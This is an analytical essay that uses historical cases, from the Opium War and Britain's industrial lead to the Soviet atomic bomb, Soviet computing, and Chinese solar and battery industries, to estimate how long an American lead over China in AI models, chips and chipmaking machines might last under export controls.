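Steam power and iron hulls helped the British mainly by letting them move where they liked. The *Nemesis*, an iron steamer belonging to the East India Company, needed only six feet of water and could travel against wind and tide. It landed troops, attacked Chinese junks in shallow creeks, and towed large sailing warships to within range of forts. In July 1842 the British used this mobility to take Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, with about 7,000 troops against close to 3,000 defenders. Britain had far fewer soldiers than China overall, but it had more at the decisive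 point because it could choose where to fight.

Britain also had far better gunnery than China, even before its steamers arrived. In November 1839, two British sailing frigates fought 29 Chinese vessels near Canton and sank or badly damaged several, while only one British sailor was wounded. Marginal Revolution's *Why did the British surpass China in matters military?* (2016) quotes the historian Tonio Andrade, who gives experimental science as much credit as steam and factories. During the eighteenth century, Europeans had learned to measure the speed of a projectile, allow for wind resistance and make more consistent gunpowder.

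China's government was also weak. In *The Age of Gunpowder*, a review of Andrade's book, Vries (2017) points out that the ruling Qing dynasty collected little tax. Its military spending was falling, and was a fraction of Britain's both per person and as a share of GDP. Failed campaigns in Burma and Vietnam in the late eighteenth century had not led to reform. Commanders feared punishment for delivering bad news, and the official in charge at Canton reported early defeats to the emperor as victories.

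Britain also drew a large part of its force from India, so comparing the British and Chinese populations overstates how outnumbered Britain was.

Bryan (2016) explains in *The Age of Gunpowder*, an article on Andrade's work, that China also lost to Japan, a much smaller country, in 1894, although their weapons were about equally good. Poor organisation could therefore lose China a war without any technological gap. Technology probably explains why British losses in the Opium War were so small, but it is less certain that China would have won with equal weapons.

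Britain's lead gave it limited power over China. The peace treaty gave Britain Hong Kong, reparations and access to five ports. Britain did not try to govern China, which would have taken far more than 12,000 men.

### How larger countries overtook Britain

British industrial output per person rose by about 80 per cent between 1860 and 1913, but American and German output rose much faster.

The United States passed Britain in total manufacturing before it did so in manufacturing per person. In 1900 the average American produced 69 per cent as much as the average Briton, but there were about 1.85 times as many Americans, so total US output was 28 per cent higher. By 1913 the average American also produced about 10 per cent more than the average Briton (126 to 115). If the shares in the table changed steadily, the US total passed Britain's in about 1892. Britain had been the world's largest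 manufacturer for only about three decades.

Germany reached 85 on the index by 1913. With roughly 40 per cent more people than Britain, it had about the same total output.

British inventors were still developing new industrial technology. William Perkin made the first successful synthetic dye in London in 1856, the same year that Henry Bessemer announced a cheap way to make steel, and Charles Parsons built a practical steam turbine in 1884. But German firms came to dominate synthetic dyes, and the United States became the largest steelmaker. The ChinaTalk interview quotes the historian Elting Morison, who argued that everything needed for the change from iron to steel was in place by 1857. Ironworkers and owners slowed the change by resisting it, because steel threatened the skills and ranks on which their trade depended.

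American manufacturers had a home market large enough to justify building specialised machine tools that made thousands of identical parts. Workers could then assemble a product without filing each piece to fit. The method spread across industries, including sewing machines and bicycles. Universities endowed with federal land trained mechanical engineers in every part of the country. Ding thinks this broad training explains why the United States, rather than Germany with its more advanced chemical industry, became the leading economy.

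The United States had both training and size, so Belgium and Russia are more useful for separating their effects. Belgium scored 88 on Bairoch's index in 1913, slightly above Germany, but had too few people to become a great industrial power. Russia had far more people than either but scored only 20. Population mattered once a country had adopted the new methods, and Britain could not stop large countries from adopting them.

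### Japan and the United States in electronics

From the 1970s, Japanese companies took much of the world market for consumer electronics and important semiconductor components. By the late 1980s they sold about half of the world's semiconductors. Japan had a clear lead in several of the most valued products of the time, although it had only about half as many people as the United States.

Many Americans expected Japan to overtake the United States. In one poll from the late 1980s, more respondents worried about Japan than about the Soviet military threat. Japan's productivity reached about 90 per cent of the American level but stalled in the 1990s.

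Ding accepts that fiscal and monetary policy contributed, but puts more weight on American firms' wider use of computers. Japan made excellent components, but it had only a few strong university departments and trained too few software engineers for the rest of the economy. American universities could set up computer science courses more freely, and the United States attracted engineers from abroad.

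The lead brought Japan wealth but little power over the United States, which it relied on for defence and export sales. In 1986 Japan signed an agreement that restricted how its chip makers set prices. South Korean firms later took much of the memory business, while American firms led in microprocessors and software.

Japan's failure to overtake the United States is less informative than it seems because, as Weinberg points out, Japan's population was much smaller. Japan needed about twice the American productivity to match total US output, and a lead in a few products could not raise its productivity that much.

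The United States today is in a position similar to Japan's in 1988, with fewer people than its rival and a lead in a few critical products. Analysts usually compare China to Japan instead, because Japan was the challenger that stalled. AI would have to raise productivity in most industries for the American lead to resemble Britain's in 1860 more than Japan's.

### How technologies arrive and how much people use them

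These cases involve a few countries. In *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (2017), Comin and Mestieri looked for a general pattern across 25 technologies and 139 countries over two centuries.

Comin and Mestieri drew a curve for each technology in each country, showing how much the country used it over time. The curves have similar shapes but different positions. A curve is further to the right if the technology arrived later, a difference they call the adoption lag. It is lower if the technology was used less even in the long run, after allowing for the country's income, a difference they call the intensity of use.

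| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag in years | Average use, relative to Western countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spinning machines | 1779 | 130 | 83% |
| Railway freight | 1825 | 69 | 72% |
| Cars | 1885 | 36 | 27% |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 55% |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 | 47% |

The average lag was 42 years, but it fell steadily for newer inventions, and fell faster in poor countries than in rich ones. The gap in use widened, however. For technologies invented a century later, use outside the West was about 40 per cent lower relative to Western use. Average income in Western countries, which in the study include Japan, was 1.9 times that of other countries in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. Differences in how technology spread account for about three-quarters of that increase. Much of their effect in the nineteenth century came from technologies arriving late, and in the twentieth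 from countries using them less.

The study doesn't explain why poor countries use technologies less. Its method also depends on the curves having the same shape everywhere, and only 65 per cent of the estimates were precise and plausible enough to keep.

Both sides of the argument about chips can use these findings. Supporters of the American case can say that China might receive every important model within months and still gain less from it for decades. Supporters of the Chinese case can answer that new technologies now reach other countries too quickly for anyone to keep them scarce, so the outcome depends on how well a country uses them, which it can improve through its own training and investment.

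More recent data favour the second view, though only slightly. Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the study to 31 technologies. They still found a widening gap in the use of pre-1990 inventions, but developing countries matched or passed rich ones in 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks. For 4G, their use was 135 per cent of the rich countries' level. WIPO's *How Intensively Are New Technologies Used?* presents this as a sign that digital technologies help poor countries catch up. However, the mobile data count everyone within range of a network, whether or not they use it, so they measure coverage and show little about what firms do with the networks.

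The same distinction applies to AI, since a chatbot reaches a new country almost at once but rebuilding a company around AI takes years. China also appears to be ahead of the typical follower in how fully its firms use AI. In the survey of generative AI use that Qian and Liu cite, the share of Chinese firms that had fully implemented it was 79 per cent of the American share, well above the 47 per cent that Comin and Mestieri found for the average technology outside the West.

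Followers have also closed industrial gaps before. In *The Spread of Manufacturing to the Periphery 1870-2007*, Bénétrix finds that between 1920 and 1990 less industrialised countries tended to increase manufacturing per person faster than more industrialised ones. This tendency was strongest from 1950 to 1973. Such catching up took generations, so it is less of a threat to a leader that needs its lead for only a few decades.

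### China's industry in 1842 and now

After the Opium War, Chinese reformers wanted steamships and accurate guns but could not easily make them. They lacked lathes and other precision tools, which one Chinese engineer of the time called "machines that make machines". British technology was therefore hard to copy even when China could buy examples of it. Today China has a similar weakness in only some fields, most importantly the machines for making advanced chips.

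Bairoch's figures allow a rough comparison with the present:

| Leader and rival | Rival's population relative to leader | Rival's manufacturing per person relative to leader | Rival's total manufacturing relative to leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain and China, 1860 | 16 | 6% | 1.0 |
| Britain and Germany, 1900 | 1.4 | 52% | 0.7 |
| Britain and the United States, 1900 | 1.85 | 69% | 1.3 |
| United States and China, mid-2020s | 4.0 | about 75% | 3 |

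Measured by volume of goods, as in the last row, China today looks much more like the United States of 1900 than like Qing China. It has modern industry, has far more people than the leading country and produces somewhat less per person. Britain's victory over China in 1842 is therefore a poor precedent for an American lead, and a better one is Britain's loss of first place to the United States.

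The comparison with 1900 has limits. America's population was growing quickly then, while China's is now shrinking. Manufacturing is also a smaller part of the economy than it was then, and China's total output per working-age person is only about 30 per cent of America's. Steam engines and machine tools made each worker more productive, but people still had to run them. If AI workers can replace people in most jobs, the leading country can increase its workforce as well as its productivity. Britain could increase its workforce only by recruiting abroad.

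China's industry could also shorten the delay before it automates physical work. ChatGDP, an economics blog, adapts Comin and Mestieri's idea to AI. A firm automates a task when a machine becomes cheaper than a worker, so countries with low wages or expensive machines automate later. The delay depends on how fast machines get cheaper:

delay = time for machine costs to halve × log₂(cost disadvantage)

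If machine costs halve every three years, a country where machines are ten times less competitive with workers than elsewhere automates about ten years later. ChatGDP applies this reasoning to poor countries but not to China, partly because Chinese car factories already have robots that newer robots can replace.

Chinese wages are lower than American ones, which makes machines less competitive with workers in China. If Chinese wages were 30 per cent of the American level, in line with output per person of working age, machines would be 3.3 times less competitive there and China's delay would be about five years. But machines may also be cheaper in China. Morgan Stanley's estimates for Tesla's robot imply that it would cost 2.8 times as much without Chinese parts. If American firms had to pay that premium and Chinese firms did not, China's disadvantage would shrink to a factor of about 1.2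 and its delay to less than a year. While American firms can still buy Chinese parts, they avoid much of that premium and the delay stays closer to five years.

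## How long guarded technologies stayed ahead in the past

Export controls rest on the idea that a leader can stay ahead longer by guarding its technology. Western governments have guarded some past leads much more strictly than others. The United States kept the atomic bomb secret even from Britain, which had helped to build it. The United States and its allies used shared lists to restrict computer sales to the Soviet bloc, but they did almost nothing to keep solar and battery technology from China.

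### The atomic monopoly

The United States tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, so the monopoly lasted just over four years. Most American experts had expected it to last longer. *How Long Until Armageddon?* (Gordin) collects their forecasts, and *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces the CIA's.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
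|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | 1945 | about 1951 |
| Leslie Groves, head of the American bomb project | 1945 | 1950 to 1965, in three different statements |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| CIA | August 1949 | mid-1953, or mid-1950 at the earliest |

The CIA repeated its forecast five days before the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build one, according to War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake*.

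People with more secret information tended to make worse forecasts. Groves knew that an Anglo-American trust controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, and he doubted that Soviet industry could recover from the war quickly enough to build the necessary plants. Shortages of uranium and industrial capacity did delay the Soviet project more than physics did. But Stalin could take factories from eastern Europe, send prospectors across Central Asia and leave civilians short of goods.

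The uranium monopoly was also weaker than it looked, because hardly anyone had searched for the metal before the war. Soviet mines produced enough ore, although some of it contained only 1 or 2 per cent uranium, compared with 50 per cent or more in the best Western ore.

The CIA had evidence that the Soviet Union was producing uranium on a large scale. In January 1947, a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of purified calcium a month. American factories made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, was useful only for extracting uranium metal, and the shipments implied up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts relied on prewar geological surveys instead. Estimates of Chinese chip output that start from known supplies of memory could go wrong in the same way, so they are worth checking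 against indirect signs, such as purchases of materials and machines.

None of the forecasts explicitly allowed for the Soviet agents inside the American project, who passed on details. Soviet scientists also knew after Hiroshima that a bomb was possible. Even so, the Soviet Union took four years from the end of the war to test one, while the American project had taken about three and a half. The stolen information probably saved time on design, but the Soviet Union still had to build the industry to make a bomb.

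Gordin also blames vague wording. Forecasters said "five years" in 1945, 1947 and 1949 without specifying whether they meant a reactor, a test or a stockpile. Forecasts of Chinese extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) chipmaking machines have the same fault if they don't distinguish a working prototype from mass production.

The lead in hydrogen bombs was shorter. The United States tested its first large thermonuclear device in November 1952. Nine months later, the Soviet Union tested a smaller bomb that used some fusion fuel, and in November 1955 it tested a full two-stage design. The lead was nine months or three years, depending on what counts as a hydrogen bomb. The Soviet Union dropped the 1955 bomb from an aircraft, six months before the United States first tested a hydrogen bomb that way.

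The United States gained little politically from its atomic monopoly. In June 1946 it proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union responded the same month with the Gromyko Plan (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021, *International Control of Powerful Technology*). The two governments never agreed. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June Soviet forces blocked the land routes to West Berlin. The United States had only about 50 bombs at the time, and a threat to use them over the blockade was hard to believe.

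The American nuclear monopoly may have discouraged a Soviet invasion of western Europe, although CIA analysts did not think Moscow was planning one. This example is a reason to doubt that a lead in AI would force concessions from China. It is less relevant to economic output, because a country can use AI workers every day without threatening anyone.

### Soviet computers and the decision to copy IBM

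The Soviet Union started close to the frontier in computing. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, dates the first Soviet stored-program computer to 1951, two years after the first British one. American companies then found a huge market in business record-keeping, while Soviet officials saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation. IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400-series computers between 1960 and 1963. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 M-20 and M-220 machines in about 15 years.

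Western governments set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) in 1949. Its members were the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan. They agreed on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc, but no treaty obliged them to enforce the lists. CoCom lasted until 1994.

By the mid-1960s the American lead in computers was overwhelming, and Soviet officials decided to copy a Western design. V. K. Levin, who led the pilot project, describes the choice in his memoir *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part I)*, published by the Russian Virtual Computer Museum. In January 1967 a commission called for copying a foreign computer's structure exactly, so that Soviet machines could run foreign programs. Officials considered British and German models, which were cheaper to license, but settled on IBM's System/360 at the end of 1969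 because IBM's manuals were more complete and Soviet bookshops already sold some of them in translation. *Time* reported that KGB agents had evidently taken a System/360 from West Germany.

The System/360's software was easy to get. IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars on it, but thousands of customers had copies, and Goodman saw no effective way to deny it to the Soviet bloc. The machines were much harder to reproduce. Between 70 and 80 research and production organisations worked on the copies, called Ryad. CIA's *Advancing Soviet Technologies* (1987) notes that copying the System/360 took longer than IBM had needed to develop it.

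CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) estimated the lag by comparing when each country first delivered equivalent products:

| Technology | Soviet lag in years |
|---|---|
| Memory chips | 3–5 |
| Microprocessors | 4–6 |
| Minicomputers | 4–6 |
| Mainframes | 7–8 |
| High-performance disk storage | about 10 |

The CIA expected these lags to grow slightly in the following years. Soviet engineers needed at least three years to adapt an American chip and begin pilot production, so they could not catch up by copying.

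The Soviet Union was much further behind in the number of chips it made than in their performance. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller, which implies 60,000 to 600,000 chips. If the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years, a lag of four to six years made each Soviet chip only four to eight times less powerful. Low output also slowed improvement, because manufacturers find the steps that ruin chips faster when they produce in large numbers. Huawei faces the same difficulty if it makes few AI chips.

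The Soviet government could still supply computers to its most important users. It built an estimated five to ten large Elbrus computers a year, about as many as the American company Cray Research delivered, though Cray's were much more powerful. The CIA judged that high-priority military and civilian projects had enough computers and that everyone else had too few. China could likewise concentrate its chips on a few projects.

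### Export controls or the Soviet system

Soviet buyers often evaded CoCom export controls. *The Cold War History of Export Controls* (Galeev and Sastry) describes a semiconductor smuggling ring that operated from 1977 to 1980 and the diversion of American VAX computers in 1983. In the best-known case, the Japanese company Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian company Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled machine tools that made Soviet submarine propellers quieter. The Foreign Service Journal (2025) values the tools at $17 million.

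The Soviet Union smuggled in equipment but still had trouble using it well. Soviet ministries often competed for the same machines. A truck factory, military plants, the state tourist agency and the Soviet Olympic Committee might all try to get the same IBM computer, sometimes through different intelligence services.

Some evidence suggests that the controls worked. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) cites Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort and estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Mountain had an interest in finding that the controls worked, and he did not say how much of the lead they caused. Jamestown Foundation's *Can Export Controls Win a New Cold War* also calls the controls successful, but says the communist countries made the job easier by choosing to trade little with the West.

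Cases where the Soviet Union obtained the technology legally are better evidence of what caused the lag. In December 1976 a Japanese company handed over a complete factory in Yerevan for making plated-wire computer memory, which the company itself stopped making that year. The factory could make 120 million bits a year, but it produced fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5 per cent of its capacity. The 1985 CIA report attributes the shortfall to poor Soviet metals.

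Computers that did reach users often stood idle. An agricultural institute in Uzbekistan ran its machines for three hours a day instead of the planned fifteen. Its Ryad computer kept overheating because the room had no air conditioning. Goodman writes that by 1979 Soviet factories were making more computers than the country could support. Managers earned bonuses for the number of computers produced, so they had little reason to repair machines or help customers.

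The Soviet system therefore explains most of the failure to spread computers through the economy. Export controls probably contributed more to the lag in advanced chips, where the Soviet Union needed many specialised machines and materials at once. The CIA's 1987 report lists both as causes, and nobody has reliably separated their effects.

Soviet computing is the strongest precedent for a lasting lead, since the Soviet Union never caught up. But China is a much more capable follower. *Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that Chinese firms obtain restricted technology and improve on it. They have recruited specialists from ASML and TSMC and sell to customers around the world. The Soviet chip industry could sell only within the communist bloc, as Freethink's *Why the USSR and China fell behind the US* points out, and depended mainly on the Soviet military. China can also retaliate by cutting off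 rare earths.

### Solar panels and batteries

Bell Labs in the United States demonstrated the first practical silicon solar cell in 1954. American, Japanese and German companies led the industry for most of the next half-century. In 2001 Chinese companies made about 1 per cent of the world's solar cells. By 2008 China was the largest producer, and by 2022 it had more than 80 per cent of the world's capacity at each main stage of manufacturing.

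Chinese solar companies could enter the industry quickly because Western suppliers sold them complete production lines and some founders had trained abroad. Shi Zhengrong, who founded Suntech in 2001, had studied and worked in Australia. Germany subsidised solar power heavily, so Chinese factories could grow on exports before China had much demand of its own.

The price of solar panels had long fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number ever made doubled. The companies that expanded fastest gained the most experience, and low prices brought in more customers. Panel prices fell by more than 80 per cent between 2010 and 2020. The United States imposed tariffs on Chinese panels in 2012, and the European Union did so in 2013. The tariffs could protect Western markets, but by then Chinese companies already had the technology, the factories and the suppliers.

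Battery makers followed a similar path. Japan's Sony sold the first commercial lithium-ion battery in 1991. CATL, founded in China in 2011, had become the largest maker of electric-vehicle batteries by 2017. The price of battery packs fell by about 90 per cent between 2010 and 2023. China's share of electric-vehicle cells, nearly 80 per cent, is partly due to the chemistry that A123 failed to make profitable.

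China protected its battery makers' home market. For several years from 2015, buyers of electric vehicles could get subsidies only if the battery came from a list of approved suppliers, which excluded the leading South Korean companies. Local governments also provided money. *Winning the Defining Contest* (Williams, 2025) describes how the city of Hefei began moving its resources into high-tech manufacturing in 2008 and now runs twelve government-backed investment funds, with electric vehicles among its main industries.

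Beijing has since begun to guard this lead. In July 2025 it restricted exports of technology for making battery cathodes.

Solar power is a good precedent for what China can do when foreign companies sell it the production equipment, but a weaker one for AI chips, because export controls cover the best chipmaking equipment. Fedasiuk's forecast that China could flood the world with chips as it did with solar cells depends on China first making this equipment itself.

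### Five features that affect how long a lead lasts

The three cases suggest five questions to ask about any guarded technology:

- **Is one sample or document enough to copy it?** Anyone with IBM's software could run it. A stolen chip showed Soviet engineers its circuits but not how to manufacture them.
- **How much unwritten skill does it take?** Engineers learn how to raise the yield of a chip factory largely by running one, so a follower has to hire experienced people or repeat the learning.
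- **How many suppliers must the follower replace?** Chinese solar companies could buy from existing suppliers. The Soviet computer industry had to reproduce most of its supply chain.
- **How fast does the frontier move?** An atomic bomb of 1945 design was still a formidable weapon in 1949, but by the time Soviet engineers had copied a chip, American companies were selling a better one.
- **How large is the follower's market?** A large market pays for factories and gives engineers more chances to find faults. An atomic bomb needs only one customer, the state.

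In the table, a feature scores 0 if it helps the follower, 2 if it helps the leader, and 1 if it falls in between. The last three columns apply to China today. The scores are judgements, and another analyst could reasonably change several of them by a point.

| Feature | Atomic bomb | Soviet computer chips | Solar panels and batteries | AI models | AI chips | Chipmaking machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
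| Hard to copy from a sample or document | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Unwritten skill | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Suppliers to replace | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fast-moving frontier | 0 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Follower's market too small | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 9 | 2 | 3 | 6 | 7 |

**Models** are the easiest of the three to copy. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) compares open-weight models to strong encryption, which the United States once classed as a munition. Researchers published the methods, programmers shared the code, and the government had largely dropped its export controls by 2000. American companies can stay ahead only by continually releasing better models, since Chinese companies match each one in about seven months.

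**Chips** take longer because a follower has to manufacture them in large numbers. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) compares them to enriched uranium, since both are physical goods that are hard to make and that governments can track. The comparison is useful but limited, because control of nearly all known uranium in the 1940s did not stop the Soviet Union from finding more. China has similarly used smuggled chips and stockpiled memory to get around the controls. Huawei's chips are three to four years behind Nvidia's, close to the Soviet lag in memory chips.

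**Chipmaking machines** should be the hardest to copy. An EUV machine has more than 100,000 parts, including mirrors and lasers from specialised German companies, and an engineer who took one apart would not learn how to make those parts. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* explains that American controls also aim to stop Chinese machine makers from buying Western components. China therefore has to replace several layers of suppliers.

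Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, says a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies aims to make the country over 70 per cent self-sufficient across the chip supply chain by 2028. An analyst quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire* considers that date "not credible" for the most advanced chips. Soviet experience supports this doubt, since it suggests that a few missing parts can hold up the whole chain.

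China's large market is the main difference from the Soviet case, and it helps the follower in all three technologies. Export controls give Chinese machine makers a protected home market, much as they do for Huawei. Slow progress at the frontier would also help the machine makers eventually, because a Chinese EUV machine would stay useful for many years.

### Why the leads may end at different times

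ASML shipped its first trial EUV machines in 2010, but chipmakers began mass production with the technology only in 2019. Chinese firms might need half as long, since they already know the technology works. If they finished a usable prototype in 2028, they would be making large numbers of chips by around 2032 or 2033. The American lead in chips could therefore outlast the lead in machines by several years.

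Chinese models could catch up well before that. Training a good model takes far fewer chips than running tens of millions of AI workers. Running that many requires the kind of mass production that the Soviet chip industry never achieved. Controls on machines and memory are therefore more likely to preserve a lead in the number of AI workers than in their quality.

An average of these cases would be misleading because it depends heavily on which ones are included. The atomic monopoly lasted about 4 years, the Western lead in solar cells about 7 years after Chinese companies entered in earnest, and the overwhelming American lead in computers about 25 years, from the mid-1960s until the Soviet Union broke up in 1991. The average of the three is 12 years. Leaving out computers lowers it to between 5 and 6, while keeping all three and adding the hydrogen bomb, where the lead lasted 3 years, lowers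 it to about 10.

The figure for computers is also incomplete, because the Soviet Union collapsed before anyone could see whether it would catch up. The cases are better evidence about which leads should last longest than about how many years any of them will last.
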